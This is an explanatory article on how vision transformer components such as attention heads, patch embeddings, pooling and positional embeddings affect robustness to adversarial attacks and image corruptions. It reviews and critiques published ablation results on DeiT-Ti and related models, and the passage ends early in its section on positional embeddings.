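# Which parts of a vision transformer affect its robustness: attention, positional embeddings and token mixers

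## The parts of a vision transformer and how its robustness is measured

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small square patches, turning each patch into a vector, and passing information between the vectors through a stack of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, had dominated computer vision since 2012 when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible.

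Vision transformers cope well with noisy, blurred or deliberately altered images. Self-attention, the operation that moves information between patches, was easy to credit for this because it is their most obvious difference from convolutional networks, but there are many others. "Robust" can also mean several things, since a network may keep most of its accuracy in fog and lose all of it when an attacker alters the images. Both the parts and the measurements therefore need to be defined before experiments on them make sense.

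### From pixels to a prediction

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the original architecture but changes the training so that the model can learn from ImageNet-1K alone. ImageNet-1K contains about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Most experiments on components use DeiT as the baseline.

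DeiT takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid, which gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned linear map, the same for all patches, turns these numbers into a vector of length D, called a token. This step is the patch embedding. D is 192 in DeiT-Ti, 384 in DeiT-S and 768 in DeiT-B, which have about 5, 22 and 86 million parameters respectively.

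The network then puts an extra token, called the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token starts out as the same learned vector for every image. The network also adds a positional embedding to each of the 197 tokens, which is a learned vector for that token's place in the sequence. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about how the patches are arranged in the image, so the model has to learn from data that, for example, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

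Twelve blocks follow, all with the same structure but with different weights. If $z$ is the matrix of tokens entering a block, the block computes

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, and LN is layer normalization, which brings the numbers in each token to a standard scale. The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" are residual connections, so each half of the block adds to the tokens rather than overwriting them. After the last block, a linear classifier uses only the class token to produce 1,000 scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The patch tokens can affect the prediction only through the information that self-attention has moved into the class token. Some variants drop the class token and classify the average of the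 patch tokens.

### Self-attention

The formula at the centre of the block is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The network uses three learned linear maps to compute three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as rows, these form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key scores how much token j's value should contribute to token i's output. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and token i's output is the weighted average of all the values. If a patch's query matches the key of its right-hand neighbour far better than any other key, the output is close to a copy of the neighbour's value. If it matches every key equally well, the output is a plain average over the whole image. With 197 tokens there are 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights,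 which the network recomputes for each image.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, helps training. Vaswani and colleagues point out that the dot product of two vectors with $d$ independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance $d$. Without the division, a large $d$ would give large scores, which push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

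Each DeiT block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value maps, with $d = 64$. DeiT-Ti has 3 heads per block, DeiT-S has 6 and DeiT-B has 12. Another linear map combines the heads' outputs into vectors of length D. In the lowest layers of their trained models, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads spread their attention weight over most of the image, while others concentrated it on nearby patches.

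### Token mixing and channel processing

The second half of the block never moves anything between patches. Its MLP widens each token from D to 4D numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and narrows the result back to D. So a block does two separate jobs, and Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*, made the separation explicit by writing the block with a blank in it:

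$$Y = \mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)) + X, \qquad Z = \sigma(\mathrm{Norm}(Y)W_1)W_2 + Y.$$

The token mixer moves information between tokens. The second expression is the channel processing, which transforms the features inside each token. Here $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices.

Self-attention is one kind of token mixer. An MLP applied across positions also connects every patch with every other, but its mixing weights are the same for all images after training. Average pooling replaces each token with the mean of its immediate neighbourhood and has no learned weights. A convolution applies the same learned local filter at every position. These mixers differ in how far they reach and in whether the mixing depends on the image, and either property could plausibly affect robustness.

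Yu and colleagues note that token mixing and channel mixing are not completely separate. Attention also mixes channels, because its value and output maps recombine the features within each token. Replacing attention with pooling therefore removes some channel processing along with the attention weights.

### Why position has to come from outside

Self-attention compares the contents of tokens and makes no use of their order. Shuffle the rows of the input with a permutation matrix $P$, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The output becomes

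$$\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^{\top}P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)PV = P\,\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

which is the old output with its rows shuffled in the same way. The MLP treats every token alike, so it preserves this property, and so do normalization and the residual connections. Now leave the class token where it is and shuffle only the 196 patches. The class token ends up with exactly the same vector as before, and the prediction cannot change.

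Without a positional signal, a vision transformer treats a photograph of a dog and the same photograph with its patches shuffled as the same input. Dosovitskiy and colleagues call this treating the image as a "bag of patches". The arrangement of pixels inside each patch is still preserved, since the linear embedding has a separate weight for each of the patch's 768 numbers. Adding positional embeddings before the first block lets the model distinguish the two images, because a patch of fur at the top left then produces a different token from the same fur at the bottom right.

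### Attacks

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition. Given an image $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in class $c$, and a limit $\epsilon$, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier puts in another class. The distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value, written $\ell_\infty$, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so papers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of 255. At 1/255 each value may shift by one brightness level, and at 4/255 by four, which is about 1.6% of the full range.

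Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains under such changes. Nobody can try every permitted $z$, so an experiment reports accuracy against one particular attack, and a better attack may lower it.

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

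$L$ is the loss, which training reduces, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM moves every value once, by the full $\epsilon$, in that direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

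$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls back to the limit any value that has gone past it. Mądry and colleagues started the attack from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone.

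Croce and Hein later found two weaknesses in PGD. Its fixed step size often suits the problem badly, and the gradient of the standard loss, cross-entropy, rounds to zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant can therefore leave PGD with no gradient to follow, even though every prediction stays the same. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that such rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The public leaderboard RobustBench scores defences this way, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via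 Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

At each training step, an attack approximates the inner maximum by finding a change $\delta$ that raises the loss for the current weights, and the optimizer then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) used a single attack step at epsilon 4/255 to limit the computation needed for ImageNet training.

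Models with standard training, which uses only ordinary images, fall to 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, so studies of these models use smaller epsilons. Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, use FGSM and five-step PGD at 1/255, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) goes down to 0.5/255. Scores from these settings can rank models with standard training, but they don't carry over to the larger epsilons that adversarial training is meant to withstand.

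### Corruptions and unfamiliar images

Corruption robustness is how well a model handles image damage that no attacker chose. The standard test is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Performance is averaged over the corruptions, whereas adversarial attacks test the worst case. There are also four extra corruptions, which some later work includes. For example, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) evaluates on all 19.

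The usual summary is mean corruption error, mCE. For each corruption $c$, add up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mCE is the average of the 15 results as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions such as fog from counting much more than mild ones such as brightness.

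Published mCE figures are not always on the same scale. For a DeiT-S with 79.9% clean accuracy, Mao and colleagues report 54.6 and Bai and colleagues report 42.8. Mao and colleagues' figure for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, agrees with the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich report, so the most likely explanation is that Bai and colleagues averaged the raw errors without dividing by AlexNet's. Figures can be compared within either paper, but not between the two.

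Four other test sets measure robustness to distribution shift, where the test images differ in kind from the training images.

- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected them by downloading pictures and deleting every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Other networks fail on them too, but a ResNet-50's dismal score is partly built in, which tilts any comparison between it and a transformer.
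- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 classes, as *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) sets out.
- ImageNet-Sketch has over 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints validation images with artistic filters that destroy texture and keep the overall shape. Some studies use a version with only 16 classes.

Retention rate is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. It can rank models differently from raw accuracy. A model that scores 80% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones has a retention rate of 75%, while one that scores 70% and 56% has a rate of 80%, although it gets fewer corrupted images right. The clean images have to be comparable to the altered ones. ImageNet-R has no clean originals, so *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* uses the validation images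 of the same 200 classes as its baseline and restricts the model's answers to those classes on both sets.

### What an ablation can show

An ablation removes or swaps one component, keeps the rest fixed and measures the change. Mao and colleagues, for instance, start from DeiT-Ti, replace one part at a time, train each variant and test it under attack. If the training recipe and the test stay the same, a clear difference in robustness comes from the swap. The effect has been shown only for that model, size and recipe, and it takes another experiment to learn whether it holds for a network 15 times larger or after adversarial training. An ablation also doesn't explain why a part matters, and its result can mislead because other things tend to change together with the component.

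One is clean accuracy, because a variant that classifies ordinary images better will usually classify damaged ones better too, even if its accuracy drops just as much. An early version of the ImageNet-C work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), found this in convolutional networks. The mCE fell steadily from AlexNet to ResNet, but accuracy gains explained most of the fall, and the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy had hardly improved. Using retention rate helps, as does comparing models with the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues call a comparison unfair when one model leads by as little as 1.8 points of clean accuracy.

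Models being compared can also differ in size and compute. The same authors criticize earlier comparisons for setting a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters against a vision transformer of about 86 million. Such differences are easier to miss within a single ablation. When Mao and colleagues moved some of DeiT-Ti's blocks to a finer grid of patches, the computation per image rose from 1.3 to 3.4 billion operations, so they were testing the extra computation along with the new layout.

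The last confound is an attack too weak to find a model's failures. FGSM takes only one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal. A component that makes gradients small or erratic can raise accuracy under FGSM, or under a short run of PGD, even though the adversarial examples still exist. When Croce and Hein ran the stronger AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points lower than their papers had reported.

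## Changing one component at a time in a small transformer

DeiT-Ti is small enough to train many times, so Mao and colleagues used it to test the parts of a vision transformer separately. Apart from a set of runs on positional encodings, they trained sixteen variants, all with standard training, and tested each against FGSM and five-step PGD at epsilon 1/255. The unmodified DeiT-Ti correctly classifies 72.2% of clean images, 22.3% under FGSM and 6.2% under PGD, and its mCE is 71.1.

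The paper's main text bases its conclusions on the FGSM results and leaves the PGD and corruption results to an appendix. For two of the components, the appendix results support the opposite conclusion. The table below combines these results for the five simplest swaps and adds the retention rate under each attack. All figures except mCE are percentages.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE | FGSM retention | PGD retention |
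|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 | 30.9 | 8.6 |
| Convolutional patch embedding | 73.6 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Tokens-to-token patch embedding | 74.9 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 69.6 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Window attention | 69.1 | 21.0 | 9.0 | 76.9 | 30.4 | 13.0 |
| Convolution inside the MLP | 73.9 | 31.9 | 12.7 | 65.0 | 43.2 | 17.2 |
| Average pooling, no class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 16.6 |

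Convolution inside the MLP and average pooling clearly improve robustness under both attacks, even after correcting for clean accuracy. The convolutional patch embedding barely changes the retention rate, so most of its robustness gain is what a slightly more accurate classifier would get. The other two swaps each raise the retention rate under one attack and lower it under the other.

Retention is a rough correction because it assumes that accuracy under attack should grow in proportion to clean accuracy. It also can't be calculated from mCE, which is relative to AlexNet. A second check is to compare variants with the same clean accuracy, and the sixteen variants include several such pairs. Every figure is a single number with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of half a point means little on either check.

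### Number of heads

Mao and colleagues trained versions of DeiT-Ti with one to twelve attention heads per block, shrinking the heads as they added more so that together they always covered the same 192 features. This changes how many separate attention patterns a block can form without changing the number of learned weights. With one head, a token gathers all 192 features from other tokens using a single set of attention weights, while with eight heads it can use a different set for each group of 24 features.

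| Heads | Features per head | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 69.0 | 17.6 | 4.3 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 96 | 71.7 | 21.4 | 6.1 | 72.9 |
| 3 (DeiT-Ti) | 64 | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 48 | 73.1 | 22.8 | 7.1 | 69.0 |
| 6 | 32 | 73.4 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| 8 | 24 | 73.9 | 25.2 | 8.2 | 67.7 |
| 12 | 16 | 73.5 | 24.7 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

All four measures improve up to eight heads and fall slightly at twelve. From one head to eight, clean accuracy rises by 4.9 points, but robustness rises faster, with FGSM retention going from 25.5% to 34.1% and PGD retention from 6.2% to 11.1%. Most of that improvement comes from using more than one head. Going from the usual three heads to eight adds 2.9 points under FGSM, 2.0 under PGD and 1.7 to clean accuracy.

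Mao and colleagues' explanation is that more heads supply more varied information about the image, up to the point where they become redundant. The experiment doesn't test this directly. It does show that the internal arrangement of self-attention affects robustness when nothing else in the network changes, which is a narrower claim than saying that self-attention makes a network robust.

### Patch embedding

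The original linear embedding processes each patch separately, so information from neighbouring patches is not combined before the first block. Both replacements combine pixels from neighbouring patches earlier. The convolutional embedding applies small learned filters to overlapping areas of the image before dividing it into tokens. Tokens-to-token embedding, from the T2T-ViT model, starts with much smaller overlapping pieces, runs self-attention among them, and merges neighbouring pieces in stages until a 14 by 14 grid is left.

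Mao and colleagues conclude that low-level features such as edges and corners help robustness, and that tokens-to-token is the better of the two embeddings. The FGSM results support this, as the tokens-to-token model scores 25.4% against the baseline's 22.3%. Under PGD, however, it scores 4.7%, below the baseline's 6.2%, although its accuracy on clean images is 2.7 points higher. They note this reversal in the appendix and warn against judging a model on a few benchmarks.

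A network can become more accurate against FGSM and less accurate against PGD at the same epsilon, partly because a more curved loss can raise FGSM accuracy on its own. FGSM takes a single gradient step, which works well if the loss is close to linear over the whole distance. If the loss curves, the first gradient soon stops matching the direction that increases it, and FGSM misses adversarial examples that PGD finds. PGD accuracy is 28% of FGSM accuracy for the baseline and 19% for the tokens-to-token model, so more of the latter's apparent robustness is due to the weakness of the single-step attack.

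*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested T2T-ViT as a complete model and found that adding ten transformer blocks to the 14-block version raised its robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8%. Extra size alone doesn't reliably improve robustness, since the same paper found the small plain vision transformer more robust than the larger one. Both results would make sense if the tokens-to-token front end is the fragile part and the blocks after it partly compensate, but neither experiment isolates the front end under a strong attack.

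In DeiT-Ti, the convolutional embedding raises accuracy by 0.9 points under FGSM and 0.6 under PGD, and clean accuracy by 1.4 points. The six-head variant has slightly lower clean accuracy than this model but does better on FGSM, PGD and mCE. On these numbers alone, there would be little reason to think that convolution at the input matters for robustness.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the patch embedding of a ViT-S, which is about the size of DeiT-S, with four convolutional layers. Each layer halves the resolution, so the output is still a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. They trained both versions adversarially from scratch for 50 epochs at an epsilon of 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same epsilon. Robust accuracy rose from 31.8% to 34.4%, and clean accuracy from 61.5% to 62.8%. The retention rate therefore rose from 51.7%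 to 54.8%, a larger change than the convolutional embedding produced in DeiT-Ti, and against a much stronger attack.

Singh and colleagues then improved the training by starting from a network already trained on clean images, adding heavy data augmentation and running for 300 epochs. The gap grew to 4.1 points, 48.1% against 44.0%. Part of this growth may come from the extra 100 epochs of standard training that the versions with convolution received to fit the new layers to the rest of the network. The 50-epoch comparison from scratch doesn't have this problem.

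The swap had a larger effect on kinds of attack that were not used in training. Singh and colleagues also ran attacks that limit the total size of the change instead of the change to each colour value, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. In the final models, accuracy under an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the overall length of the change, was 37.5% with ordinary patches and 50.4% with the convolutional layers. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the sum of all the changes, it rose from 15.1% to 26.7%. The swap also raised the 50-epoch score from 31.7% to 33.5% in a network with the same layout but with convolutions in place of attention in every block, so the benefit of a convolutional input doesn't depend on self-attention.

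### Blocks at different resolutions

DeiT-Ti keeps its 14 by 14 grid through all twelve blocks. Convolutional networks usually start with a fine grid and few features per position, then shrink the grid and add features. Mao and colleagues copied this design by moving some blocks to finer or coarser grids and using a pooling layer to halve the grid between stages. The first four columns below give the number of blocks on each grid.

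| 56×56 | 28×28 | 14×14 | 7×7 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 72.2 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 71.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 74.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 66.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 73.8 | 22.0 | 5.1 | 76.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 76.4 | 22.3 | 4.5 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 73.4 | 17.0 | 2.3 | 76.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 76.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 | 71.6 |

They conclude that blocks on fine grids harm robustness and that coarser grids late in the network help modestly. Moving two blocks to the 56 by 56 grid lowers FGSM accuracy by about five points and cuts PGD accuracy by more than half, whether or not the network also has a coarse stage. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so these comparisons need no correction for it. For corruptions, adding two blocks at 28 by 28 already worsens mCE by about five points, even though clean accuracy rises, and going to 56 by 56 makes no further difference.

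Coarse grids consistently help only with corruptions. Three pairs of rows differ only in whether two blocks use a 14 by 14 grid or a 7 by 7 grid, and the coarser grid improves mCE by 4 to 5.5 points in all three. PGD accuracy rises by 0.6 in one pair and falls by 0.6 and 0.4 in the others. FGSM accuracy clearly improves only when there are no fine-grid blocks.

Even the corruption gain could come from the added parameters. Blocks on the 7 by 7 grid have 384 features per token instead of 192, which roughly quadruples the weights in a block. If they keep DeiT's usual proportions, the two coarse blocks add about 2.7 million parameters to a model of about 5 million. The amount of computation stays almost the same because these blocks process only a quarter as many tokens. Clean accuracy also rises by 2.6 to 3.0 points in the same pairs.

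The fine-grid variants also have confounds. Their first blocks have only 48 features per token and a single head, which was a poor choice in the head experiment. They also start from patches of 4 by 4 pixels. But like the tokens-to-token model, they apply attention to small pieces of the image near the input, and they show the same symptom more strongly. In the two variants with 56 by 56 blocks, PGD accuracy is only 14% and 11% of FGSM accuracy. It looks as if attention close to the pixels makes a model easier to attack, at least after standard training. Changing only the patch size would be a better test of this.

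The same variants do well under distribution shift. The variant in the last row has the worst PGD accuracy of all sixteen but the best score on ImageNet-A, 11.2% against the baseline's 7.3%. The best layout for unusual photographs is almost the opposite of the best layout for resisting attacks.

### Window attention

Window attention, used in the Swin transformer, divides the grid into separate squares and lets tokens attend only within their own square. This greatly reduces computation on large images. Swin's usual window of 7 by 7 tokens would divide DeiT-Ti's grid into four windows.

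Mao and colleagues put window attention into DeiT-Ti and found that FGSM accuracy dropped from 22.3% to 21.0%. They conclude that restricting attention to local regions may harm robustness, and suggest that this is partly because it removes long-range connections. But clean accuracy also dropped, by 3.1 points, so the model kept almost the same share of its clean accuracy under FGSM, 30.9% before the change and 30.4% after.

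PGD accuracy appears to rise from 6.2% to 9.0%. The appendix reports this result only in a table, so the figure has to be matched to its variant by row order. The match looks safe because the main and appendix tables list the variants in the same order, and the text confirms that the 4.7% in the row above belongs to tokens-to-token. The 9.0% row also has the worst mCE of the group, as expected from the variant with the lowest clean accuracy.

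The one-head model and the window model have nearly the same clean accuracy, at 69.0% and 69.1%. The window model does better on FGSM (21.0% against 17.6%), PGD (9.0% against 4.3%) and mCE (76.9 against 79.5, where lower is better), so it is not unusually fragile for its clean accuracy. But window attention clearly makes DeiT-Ti a worse classifier of both clean and corrupted images. The complete Swin model also changes the resolution and the number of features, so its behaviour under corruption has to be assessed separately.

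*PatchGuard* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector based on a vision transformer, gives a theoretical argument on the other side, that overly local attention should be easier to attack. It analyses how large a change to the input must be to push a token's output in a chosen direction. A small change is enough when each token attends only to itself, but the required change tends to be larger when attention spreads over many tokens. In an accompanying experiment on a ViT-base model, vulnerability fell as attention in the last layer spread over more tokens.

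The derivation contradicts the PGD figure less directly than it seems to, because it compares widely spread attention with the extreme case of a token that attends only to itself, and a token in a 7 by 7 window can still attend to 48 others. Unrestricted attention can also concentrate on a few tokens, while a window limits where attention goes without forcing it to be sparse. Still, the 9.0% comes from one training run and a five-step attack, and showing that windows help would require a stronger attack. The experiment gives no good evidence that windows harm adversarial robustness.

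### Convolution inside the MLP

The largest gain in the study comes from a change outside self-attention, a depthwise convolution added in the middle of the MLP, which normally never mixes tokens. The modified network lays the tokens out on their 14 by 14 grid, and the convolution gives each feature its own small filter, which combines a token's value with those of its neighbours. The MLP then narrows the result as before. Filters of 3 by 3, for instance, would add 6,912 weights per block, and all the blocks together would add under 2% to the model's weights.

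Using convolution in the MLP is the only one of the five changes that clearly improves robustness to both attacks and corruptions. FGSM accuracy rises from 22.3% to 31.9%, PGD accuracy roughly doubles from 6.2% to 12.7%, and mCE improves by six points. Clean accuracy rises by only 1.7 points, to 73.9%. The eight-head model has the same clean accuracy but is less robust on all three measures, with 25.2% under FGSM, 8.2% under PGD and an mCE of 67.7.

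Accuracy on ImageNet-R rises from 32.6% to 39.0%, which fits the pattern. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is reported to rise from 20.3% to 31.9%, but the second figure may be a copying error. It matches the same variant's FGSM score and is higher than the 29.4% that Mao and colleagues report for the much larger DeiT-S.

Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the exchange of information among neighbours, combined with the long-range connections that self-attention still provides. In terms of the general block, the channel processing now includes a second token mixer, which has a short reach and applies the same filters to every image. Because the network keeps all its attention, the experiment can't show what convolution would do alone. It does show that attention by itself left the network a good deal less robust than it could be.

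It is less certain why local mixing should help. A filter that combines neighbouring tokens can average out changes that differ from one patch to the next, which would help against noise and some attacks. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) tested a similar approach, averaging each token with those around it and adjusting the spacing of that neighbourhood for each token. Applying the same average pooling to all tokens improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and the adjustable version gave a better balance. The learned convolution in DeiT-Ti avoided the loss in clean accuracy, perhaps because a learned filter can keep detail that a plain average would blur.

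The location of the change may matter too. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) tracked adversarial perturbations through a vision transformer layer by layer. Their effects were small and localized in the first three layers and grew in later ones. The MLP parts of the blocks seemed the most susceptible, which would make them a sensible place for a repair, although a large disturbance at an MLP's output may have started earlier, because attention has already altered the tokens the MLP receives.

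### Average pooling in place of the class token

The last of the five swaps removes the class token and gives the classifier the plain average of the 196 patch tokens after the final block. Clean accuracy changes only from 72.2% to 72.4%, which makes this the clearest comparison in the study. FGSM accuracy rises to 28.4%, and PGD accuracy nearly doubles to 12.0%.

Average pooling barely affects robustness to corruptions, lowering mCE from 71.1 to 70.0. Scores on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also stay within 0.1 points of the baseline. It therefore noticeably affects only adversarial robustness.

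Mao and colleagues explain the small gain in clean accuracy from switching to pooling by translation invariance, which means that moving an object within the image leaves the output unchanged. This does little to explain the larger gain under attack. Pooling alone also can't make the network invariant, because the network still adds a different positional embedding at each location.

Another possible explanation is that a class token lets an attacker change how much weight each patch gets, as well as what the patches contain. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) observes that reading from the class token is itself a kind of pooling, if one ignores the last MLP. The output is a weighted average of the patches, and the class token's query determines the weights. With average pooling, the final weights are always 1/196, so an attacker can change only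 the contents of the patches. Weights that depend on the image can still help against noise. The same paper proposes a pooling method with attention weights whose query comes from one of the input tokens, and finds it more robust than the alternatives at every level of noise on CIFAR, a standard set of small images. Those tests did not include an attacker trying to change the weights.

Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, offer a mathematical reason to expect an advantage. They bound how far the pooled output can move when the input changes slightly. Averaging $n$ tokens multiplies by a vector of $n$ entries, each equal to $1/n$, and the length of that vector is

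$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{n^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Taking a single token, such as the class token, gives a factor of 1, and summing the tokens gives $\sqrt{n}$. For 196 tokens, the factors are 1/14 for averaging, 1 for a single token and 14 for summing, so averaging should be the most stable choice and summing the least. However, these factors are upper limits for a change of a given total size. If an attacker moves every token by the same vector, the average moves by that vector too, and an attacker who may alter every pixel can aim for this.

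Their results don't follow the predicted order. They took a pretrained vision transformer, trained only a new classification head with each type of pooling, and attacked the result with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better. The second epsilon is 2/255 in the paper's text but 8/255 in its table. The higher success rates in that column suggest 8/255 is right.

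| Pooling | CIFAR-10, 3/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 3/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 18.56 | 29.38 | 34.29 | 43.99 |
| Average | 18.94 | 28.16 | 32.44 | 41.42 |
| Maximum | 20.32 | 25.97 | 31.84 | 38.07 |
| Learned weighted average | 16.93 | 25.59 | 31.57 | 40.49 |
| Attention-based | 13.90 | 14.44 | 29.54 | 32.94 |
| Sum | 10.92 | 10.92 | 20.67 | 20.68 |

Summing should be the most fragile, but it appears the most robust by a wide margin. This result is doubtful because the attack's success rate stays practically the same when the attacker's budget more than doubles. A sum of about 200 tokens is about 200 times as large as their average, and inputs that large can easily make the gradient round to zero, the same weakness that Croce and Hein found in PGD. An attack that doesn't rely on this gradient would show whether the robustness is real. The attention-based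 result on CIFAR-10 also barely changes with the budget, so it is doubtful for the same reason.

The relevant comparison for DeiT-Ti is between the class token and the average, and the difference is small. Averaging is slightly worse in one column and one to three points better in the others. Ennadir and colleagues kept the rest of the network frozen, so the patch tokens were the same whichever way the head combined them. DeiT-Ti was trained with average pooling from the start, so the network had to learn to put evidence about the class in every patch token. The images and epsilons also differ between the two experiments, but the most likely explanation is that most of DeiT-Ti's gain comes from what the network learns when it trains with average pooling, rather than from the averaging itself.

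## Positional embeddings

Mao and colleagues also trained DeiT-Ti with no positional embedding and with four different types. Without one, the model processes the image as an unordered set of patches, so it was bound to lose some accuracy. It was harder to predict how much robustness it would lose. The type of embedding could also matter, because the types enter the network at different points and an attacker who changes pixels can influence some of them more directly than others.

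### How each type enters the computation

DeiT adds a learned vector, its positional embedding, to each token before the first block. This embedding is called absolute because it marks a fixed place in the image. A sinusoidal embedding is added at the same point, but a formula fixes its values before training. *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-dimensional version, in which half of the vector holds sines and cosines of the patch's row number at several frequencies and the other half holds the same for its column number.

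A relative embedding leaves the tokens alone and changes the attention scores, depending on how far apart two patches are and in which direction. *Rethinking and Improving Relative Position Encoding for Vision Transformer* (2021) puts it into every self-attention layer of DeiT, usually on the keys only. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ then becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j + r_{ij})}{\sqrt{d}},$$

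where $r_{ij}$ is a learned vector for the offset between the two patches. All pairs with the same offset share a vector. The class token has no place on the grid, so it gets a separate one.

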